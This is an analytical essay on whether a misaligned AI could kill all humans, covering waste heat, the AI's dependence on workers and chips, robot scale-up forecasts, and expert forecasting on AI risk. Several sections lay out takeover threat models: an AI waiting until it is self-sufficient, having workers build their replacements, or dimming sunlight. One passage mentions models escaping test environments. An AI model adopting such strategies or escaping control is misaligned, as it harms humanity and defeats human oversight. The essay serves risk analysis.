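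Work that machines can't do could limit growth. Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and expects that AIs would have learned the remaining tasks by then. If they hadn't, growth would stall after little more than four doublings. Assuming energy use rose in line with production, it would then be about 400 terawatts, and the heat would warm the planet by about a quarter of a degree. So even a fairly small share of tasks that only people could do could prevent the whole danger, if it lasted.

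More efficient machines would delay the heat but might not prevent it. If every machine needed only a tenth as much energy, the industry would release a tenth of the heat, but after three or four more doublings in size it would release as much as before. An ordinary computer must also use a minimum amount of energy for each bit of information it erases. Naudé infers that energy use must eventually rise if the number of computations keeps growing.

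The source of the energy matters more. A solar panel on the ground uses sunlight that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam's analysis implies that solar power adds at most about 30% as much heat as the same amount of energy from other sources. An industry that ran on sunlight would run short of land before it heated the Earth dangerously, because panels covering all the land outside Antarctica would supply only about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings of today's energy use. The danger to people would come from losing their farmland, in some places first and eventually everywhere. Overheating the whole planet with waste heat would take a great deal of nuclear energy or fossil fuel, and the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would cause severe warming much sooner.

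Governments could also forbid the growth. Binder doubts that they would all keep to a ban, because any country that broke it would soon be far richer than the others. But this is a much weaker reason to expect the last few doublings, which would kill people, than the first several, which would make people rich and do little harm. Humans in charge of an automated economy would have every reason to stop before growth became deadly, even if they acted late. A misaligned AI in charge would not have the same reason to stop unless it cared about people or the heat interfered with its own plans.

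Warming could become deadly to people long before it seriously hindered an AI that was indifferent to them. Warming of 40°C would raise the theoretical minimum energy for computing, which is proportional to temperature, by only about 14%. Real machines would be affected more, because they would be harder to cool and solar panels work less well when hot. Still, engineers already build electronics that run at temperatures no human could survive.

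### Moving industry into space

To keep growing, an AI would soon have to leave the planet. Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes for a civilization whose energy use keeps rising: it dies, stops growing or moves its industry into space. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman says waste heat creates pressure to move. He says computer chips have little need to be on Earth, and the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat.

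His limit for the Earth is close to the danger zone. He suggests that industry could use 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere and come close to what the planet can sustain. That is at least 10,000 terawatts, or about nine doublings. Generating that much power with nuclear plants would cause about six degrees of warming. Solar power would cause less warming but need more land than there is. Davidson and Hadshar put the limit higher. They write that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the sun. In the table, the danger zone is well below that, between a sixth and two-thirds of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

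An AI that could expand into space would have a good reason not to depend on the Earth, but a weaker reason to stop using it. Growing from nine doublings to twelve would multiply its industry on the ground by eight, while the energy available in space, two billion times as much, would allow about 31 further doublings. Overheating the planet would therefore gain it very little in the long run. It might still do so for a head start of a few years, because the first machines in space would have to come from factories on Earth. Whether it gave up that head start would depend on whether it had even a slight reason to spare people.

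Moving industry off the Earth could make the planet too cold instead of too hot. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* raises the possibility of an AI capturing all of the sun's energy. Capturing far less would still harm people. By the same equation, machines that blocked a tenth of the sunlight reaching the Earth would cool it by about seven degrees, roughly the difference between today and the coldest part of the last ice age. Blocking half would cool it by about 46 degrees, to an average of around −31°C.

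## Whether an AI could keep going without people

Any of these changes to the planet would take years of mining, manufacturing and power generation, and people still do much of that work. An AI that killed its workers before machines could replace them would soon lose its electricity and eventually run out of working chips, and any community still alive by then would have outlasted it.

The research group AI Impacts made an early form of this argument in reply to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answered that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI would probably doom itself too if it killed everyone today.

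Electricity would fail first, because people run the power plants and make and fit replacement parts. Chips would last longer. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. If GPUs failed at random after an average of six years, about a fifth of today's would still work after ten years and 1% after 28. An AI that could run on a small share of its hardware might last for decades if it still had power.

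Making new chips would be much harder than maintaining existing ones. AI Impacts describes the supply chain for the most advanced GPUs as one of the most complicated ever created. Only a few companies, in different parts of the world, carry out each step, and their engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship and experience. Other organisations have found this expertise difficult to copy.

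AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might be able to work all this out for itself, but replies that the AI couldn't be confident of success without trying every step, and would otherwise be staking its future on untested skills. Robots as dexterous as people wouldn't remove the problem, since most people are that dexterous and still can't make a chip. One reader complained that the post leaves out obvious ways for an AI to reduce these difficulties. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how long. This criticism is fair, because the post gives a good reason for an AI not to kill everyone immediately but doesn't estimate how long that reason will last.

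The argument also assumes that the AI cares about its own future. An AI without long-term goals might not mind being switched off, though AI Impacts points out that it would have less reason to seize the world's resources and kill everyone. Some people kill others and then themselves, and an AI might do the same. It might also overestimate how well it could cope without people. In either case, it would stop working soon after the attack and could not pursue any survivors.

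### The work left after a collapse

Vermeer noted in Scientific American that extinction would take further action after society had started to collapse. Without working machines, an AI could not reach communities that an epidemic had missed, or keep factories running long enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The disaster would then be over, and Rodriguez expects survivors to recover in that situation.

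RAND's requirement that the AI be self-sufficient may be slightly too strict. The strongest greenhouse gases last for centuries, so an AI that had released enough of them could cause extinction even if it shut down before the last people died. But most routes in the published scenarios need someone or something to keep working.

Dependence on people protects humanity from extinction much better than it protects most individuals. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robotics. They discuss how many workers an AI would have to keep, and Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. An AI that needed 80 million workers couldn't let humanity die out, but it could let 99% of people die and still have enough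 workers.

An AI should need fewer people as machines take over more jobs. Cotra asked whether an AI civilization might soon get by with about a thousand people doing unskilled work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee thought this was possible in principle but that the number was far too low. If a machine in a Chilean mine needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be at that mine, and the same is true of forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. He guessed that such a society would need tens of millions of people. Even a thousand might be enough to continue the species if the AI let them have children, but they would survive only as long as it needed them.

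### Intelligence before self-sufficiency

One optimistic argument is that a powerful AI would still depend on people, because AI systems can't survive or reproduce without human infrastructure and superintelligence will probably arrive before AI that can sustain itself. According to this argument, if civilization collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would survive. The September 2026 revision of *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) lists this as one of 38 kinds of optimistic argument about existential risk. The paper used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about the risks of AI.

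Only one guest made this argument, whereas ten argued there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. These counts depend on who appears on the podcast, so they are very weak evidence of whether the argument is sound.

The predicted order, in which AI takes over mental work before physical work, is plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total amount of AI thinking is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Companies can copy software almost at once, but they have to build every robot and power station. The gap might still be short, because a superintelligence could help to close it. Binder argues that an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely would also be able to operate a robot, since those jobs already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. On that view, the remaining task would be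 to build enough robots.

The argument also depends on civilization collapsing after a superintelligence arrives but before it can sustain itself without people. If it arrived in 2030 and could not sustain itself until 2040, people would be safe from extinction in between only because attacking them would be a mistake for the AI. An AI that understood this could leave civilization running until then.

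### An AI that can wait

The logistics argument therefore limits when an AI could cause extinction more than whether it ever could. Cotra makes this point in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She describes a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AIs, with their chips, robots, mines and power plants, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She agrees with AI Impacts that AIs would have to reach this stage before killing the last person, but she expects people to bring them to it.

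Cotra thinks that once AIs can handle every part of their own production, AI companies and chip factories will race to let them, because automated production would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years within the AI industry. The companies would need no motive beyond making money. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

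Waiting could still be risky for an AI. Companies now replace their models within months, so one that waited ten years would probably be retired long before then, and its successors might have different goals. People could also use the time to get better at alignment, or decide to keep human staff in some factories. These risks mostly disappear after a takeover. Planned Obsolescence suggests that AIs might control the world securely while still relying on people for important physical tasks. An AI in that position could have its human workers build the machines that would replace them.

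This reply is convincing against the view that an AI's need for workers will protect humanity permanently. It is much weaker against the claim that nobody can cause extinction this way in the next few years, because that claim depends on how quickly machines can take over the work.

### How fast robots could multiply

Robot production in 2025 ranged from thousands of humanoids to tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners and other wheeled machines. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated output and recent growth for five types:

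| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for annual output to double, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the trend in humanoid robots continued, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière call that projection speculative. The starting number is tiny, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. The trend for four-legged robots is more informative, since customers buy them for inspection and security. Robotic arms are the most useful for industry and have the slowest growth.

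Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, so that demand for them was almost unlimited. They look at how production grew in past emergencies, including that of tanks and aircraft in the Second World War and of drones during the war in Ukraine. American fighter production, for example, had been growing by 25% a year and then nearly tripled each year. In the most comparable cases, the multiple by which output grew each year rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar boost today, the output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

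Factory construction and the supply of precision gears would limit humanoid production at first. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gears, which turn a motor's speed into the force that moves a joint, and the world's current supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely unless things went unusually well.

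Binder starts from a later point, when an AI can already do any remote job as well as a person. Robot production would then go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Binder's central estimate is that a fully automated economy could double about once a year, assuming no new inventions. With construction delays added, the doubling time is still well under two years, and making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result. If the owners spent half of the output on something other than growth, doubling would take 20 months.

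The two estimates differ partly because they describe different stages of automation. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots and assume that human engineers and managers run everything, so their figures describe the early years. Binder's yearly doubling describes an economy that has finished automating. Getting from the first stage to the second would take several years, because today's economy is short of the machine tools needed to make robots.

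If production reached 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, and none wore out, there would be 100 million by the end of 2033 and a billion by early 2037. Those dates are between six and ten years after the surge in demand began. Lee expects that going from a working prototype to numbers like these will take 10 to 20 years.

His longer estimate comes partly from doubts about how long robots last. When output is steady, the number of working robots equals annual output multiplied by their average working life in years. Building ten million a year would sustain 100 million robots if each lasted ten years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Much of an early fleet's work might therefore go into building replacements.

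Both growth estimates also assume that people are alive while the robots multiply. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories. Binder expects human workers to crowd into factories during the boom. The estimates therefore support the reply about a patient AI but are almost no use for judging one that attacked early. An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would have had to start with a small number of humanoids, most of them not very useful.

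### What robots can do and what people still do

Robots had become noticeably more capable by August 2026. Binder described some that could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models could also run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance because the machines couldn't see or think. Binder, a researcher who had tried and failed to automate their own job, thought AI was not yet as capable as a human worker.

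People in the field disagree about whether software or hardware limits robots more. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Lee is more worried about hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record the touch signals that guide a human hand, so robots can't learn from them. Others reply that different sensors could compensate, as radar and lasers compensate for the limits of cameras in self-driving cars.

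Binder has a good answer to the worry that robot hands are too clumsy. People who have lost a hand have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so a clever operator can do a lot with a crude tool. Most of those people also had one natural hand, which weakens the comparison. But engineers could redesign factories to suit machines. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs.

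Getting a robot to work has often been easier than deploying it widely. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a company whose robots delivered lunch along pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects the reasons are maintenance and thin profits. He expects self-driving taxis to take years to spread too, even though the technology works.

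Lee also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire a person for the rest, because a specialised machine with a human helper is usually cheaper than a humanoid robot. That person might carry parts to a robot, unload a self-driving truck or repair broken equipment. He thinks chip factories probably automated most of their routine work long ago but still need night-shift staff who know how to fix a particular machine.

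These leftover tasks matter far more to an AI's survival than to economic growth. In Binder's example, production could grow twentyfold while people still did one task in twenty. If everyone were dead, those tasks would go undone and production could stop.

After the people had gone, an AI could try to learn the tasks it still couldn't do, but its chips would be failing in the meantime. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. At the failure rate used earlier, fewer than 4% of today's GPUs would still work after 20 years. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AIs on this unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that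 companies will try. It is less clear whether they would also automate every obscure supplier of valves and solvents, since the profits there are smaller. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those jobs, so her forecast depends heavily on those robots working well.

### Ten years or fifty

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecasts that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In the debate, Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

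If an AI must be self-sufficient before it can kill everyone, the chance of extinction by a given date can't be higher than the chance of self-sufficiency by then. Someone who shares Lee's forecast therefore can't accept Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, unless they give a lot of weight to an AI that destroys itself along with everyone else. The estimate is compatible with Cotra's forecast, but if self-sufficiency within ten years has a 55% chance, it requires roughly an 18% chance that extinction follows self-sufficiency before the decade is over.

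Part of the disagreement is about machines other than robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might invent a quite different kind of machine that copies itself, perhaps one closer to living things, and that nobody can be confident that the chance of this is very low. Lee agrees that enough clever AIs would probably find something, but thinks it might take them decades. Production figures can't settle this, because nobody has built such a machine.

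Humanoid robots should provide better evidence fairly soon. Lee says he would expect AI to become self-sufficient sooner if humanoids became cheap, durable and common, even if they weren't very good. If factories automated quickly but hardly anyone bought humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would like researchers to map everything that goes into producing AI and track how many people could die without affecting production.

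## Whether the argument must name a method, and what forecasts add

Cotra allows for a self-copying machine that nobody has designed. Many people who expect extinction assume at some point in their argument that a superintelligence will think of something humans haven't. Sceptics object that nobody can test a claim that doesn't name a concrete route. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

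A complete test is impossible, since nobody would be left to record the result, but researchers can look for a route to extinction, as Vermeer's team at RAND did. How much we can learn from a failed search depends on how likely the searchers were to find a route if one existed. For someone who starts out thinking there is an even chance that a route exists, that chance should fall to about 5% if a team that would find an existing route 95% of the time finds nothing. If the team would find one only 30% of the time, the chance should fall only to about 41%.

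A search is probably closer to the 95% case for nuclear weapons, because researchers know roughly how many warheads exist and how much each can destroy. The figure could be well below 30% for a search of everything a superintelligence might invent, so a sceptic's failure to think of a method is only weak evidence that none exists.

Some popular objections don't address whether an AI could physically kill everyone. Critics have mostly made them in the press, so Swoboda's team restates three as formal arguments to evaluate them. One is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, and this could be true even if extinction were likely.

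### Predicting the result without the moves

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a strong one without being able to predict the winning moves. Kaveh rejects this comparison on logistical grounds, but it has other problems too.

Confidence about chess comes from a very long record of games. In the standard rating system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score

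1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. The formula works because players of every strength have met under the same rules, whereas humanity has never played anything much cleverer than itself. The nearest thing to a record is what humans did to other animals, which have often died out where people arrived, especially the large mammals. Many smaller and more numerous species survived, though, and nobody has driven rats to extinction despite trying hard in a lot of places.

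The chess comparison assumes that an AI has some way to win, which is partly what the dispute about extinction is about. A player with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone, however skilled. A chess player also wins by trapping one king, usually while the loser still has several other pieces on the board. Extinction would be like having to capture every piece, so the comparison supports a takeover better than it supports extinction.

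The larger problem with "it would find a way" is that it supports almost any conclusion. If the argument shows that a superintelligence could kill everyone, it also shows that a superintelligence could get what it wanted while keeping everyone alive. No obstacle could count against the argument, so it is a decent reason to put the chance of extinction above zero but a poor reason to put it at 90%.

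However, a claim can be testable without a detailed plan. The argument from waste heat leaves out what the factories would make and how the machines would work, but it includes a physical process and a quantity of energy, so anyone can check whether that much heat would make the Earth too hot for people. Sceptics can fairly ask for that level of detail.

### Evidence for each step

Sienicki and Sienicki ask for something similar in their failure-mode analysis, an engineering term for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They describe a chain in which an AI-related hazard has serious effects in the world, spreads widely, continues despite attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilization, and finally makes people's efforts to survive or recover fail. They require a separate argument for each link, which can be empirical or theoretical. They give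 gradual disempowerment its own chain because it need not involve a disaster.

They give no probability of extinction and don't score the links. They do write the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control as

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*),

but they admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so this is shorthand and not something anyone could calculate. A growing gap wouldn't by itself show that control had failed, since the existing safeguards might still have enough margin.

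The chain is useful for finding where evidence is lacking. For nuclear war, the evidence is strong for the links up to a catastrophe for civilization but weak for the last link. But a theoretical argument can count as support for a link, so people can still disagree about whether "a superintelligence would find a way" is good enough. Long chains can also mislead anyone who assigns a probability to each link and multiplies them. Six links at 50% each give less than 2% overall, while six at 80% give 26%, but both calculations assume the links are independent, and they are not, just as RAND's four requirements are not.

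Critch and Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer people who respond to extinction warnings by asking "But how?" They sort outcomes by who, if anyone, meant to kill. The five categories are, in order, unintentional killing and intentional killing by a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. A case that fits more than one category goes into the earliest. A plan to kill some people that ends up killing nearly everyone counts as intentional.

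Deaths caused by a misaligned AI could therefore fall under AI intent, if it meant to kill people, or under unintentional deaths, if people died as a by-product of its factories. Because of the order of the categories, a case in which a government and an AI both wanted people dead would go under the government. The taxonomy is a reasonable way to make sure that policymakers don't overlook a source of danger, but it can't show that any of the dangers is real, because its categories cover every case by definition, including cases that could never happen. Critch and Tsimerman also count outcomes in which "almost all" humans die, so the taxonomy leaves open whether the last survivors would die.

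In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable AIs that would destroy it. If each has an even chance of saving humanity when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that humanity is destroyed is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has only a one in ten chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

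None of the four possibilities is quite the dispersal argument. Adding it as a fifth, with a 50% chance of success, would halve both figures. The figures therefore depend on which ways of surviving someone thinks to include. The case for extinction has a similar limitation, since it relies on someone's ability to imagine ways of dying.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts also avoid the need to name a method, since a person can estimate the probability of extinction without saying how it would happen. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 experts on various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for written reasons that helped others forecast well.

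Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. A world with 4,000 survivors would have counted as extinct, so the extinction forecasts should slightly overstate the chance that nobody survives.

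The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The last column divides the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
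| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

The shares are rough, because each compares the medians of two separate questions, but they are the most direct evidence on reach in these forecasts. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, was about ten times as likely to kill everyone. Even the AI experts' figures imply survivors in about three catastrophes out of four. Greenblatt also gives extinction a one-in-four chance, but his estimate assumes that AI has already taken over, which is a much worse position than having lost a tenth of the population.

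Other forecasts from the period imply that a higher share of AI catastrophes would end in extinction or near-extinction. Users of the prediction site Metaculus gave about a 4% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 1.9% chance that it would kill more than 95%. In an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, the estimate was 5% both for a superintelligence killing a billion people and for one causing human extinction.

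Forecasters in the tournament repeatedly raised the difficulty of killing nearly everyone, which one team called "perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction". Another team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. A third compared remote communities to raccoons, which humans have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat. Forecasters who disagreed replied that an AI might make the Earth uninhabitable without meaning to, or develop "technologies not currently contemplated". AISafety.info wrote *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* partly in answer to the first team's remark.

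The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds. Readers questioned the sample in the comments. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An employee of the institute thought the change in format would affect practised forecasters less, which seems likely, but a commenter replied that nobody knew how much less.

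### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

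The evidence that the experts were also right about extinction is thin. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relationship with how worried people were about 2100. The missed AI forecasts are a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the participants did, but they provide little evidence about whether it could reach people in the Sahara.

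Some participants later estimated the risk again, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Most of them still thought extinction was unlikely. Superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the estimates were 3% and 7%.

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the worried group ended with a median estimate of a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Besides extinction, these figures include a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy at about 1% of its present size, for a million years. One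 commenter who otherwise shared the worried group's estimates thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

One of the groups' main disagreements was whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics distrusted these but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the most useful questions the groups found was whether outside testers would conclude by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The models that broke out of test environments in 2026 demonstrated roughly this sort of ability, but their escapes have no bearing on whether an AI could reach every human population.

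The institute's newer panel, surveyed in May and June 2026, answered questions about catastrophe rather than extinction. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Rapid progress meant AI that could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. If a quarter of those catastrophes ended in extinction, as the 2022 experts' figures imply, the chance of extinction would be 2.5% with rapid progress. That is only a guess, because the panels had different members and nobody asked the newer one whether the survivors would die too.

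### What surveys of researchers measure

The most quoted survey has a similar problem. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

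Someone who gave permanent disempowerment a 15% chance and extinction a 1% chance would answer the survey about the same way as someone who swapped those numbers, so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought extinction alone was. They do set an upper limit on each person's extinction estimate, because it can't be higher than their estimate for extinction or disempowerment. The median researcher in 2023 therefore put extinction at 5% or less, while Hubinger now puts it above 10% within a decade.

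Other questions in the survey have similar limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome. The example may have made respondents think of extinction, but other terrible outcomes would also fit the description. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the researchers' mean "extinction risk within 100 years" as 14.4%, although that question also included disempowerment.

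Estimates depend on who answers as well as on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% on a nearly identical question, from people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject and answered before it began. Kauk put the original question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published opinion, so they shouldn't count as 241 independent estimates. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could want that because they are worried about extinction, disempowerment or something much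 milder.

Lists of individual estimates, often called "p(doom)", combine even more varied claims. The list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* runs from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the paper warns that people define doom differently and often give no dates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents a similar list as estimates of human extinction, and gives Hinton's as 50%. Dario Amodei's 10–25% is his estimate of the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which includes harm done by people and governments as well as by AI. In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most people would die in that time.
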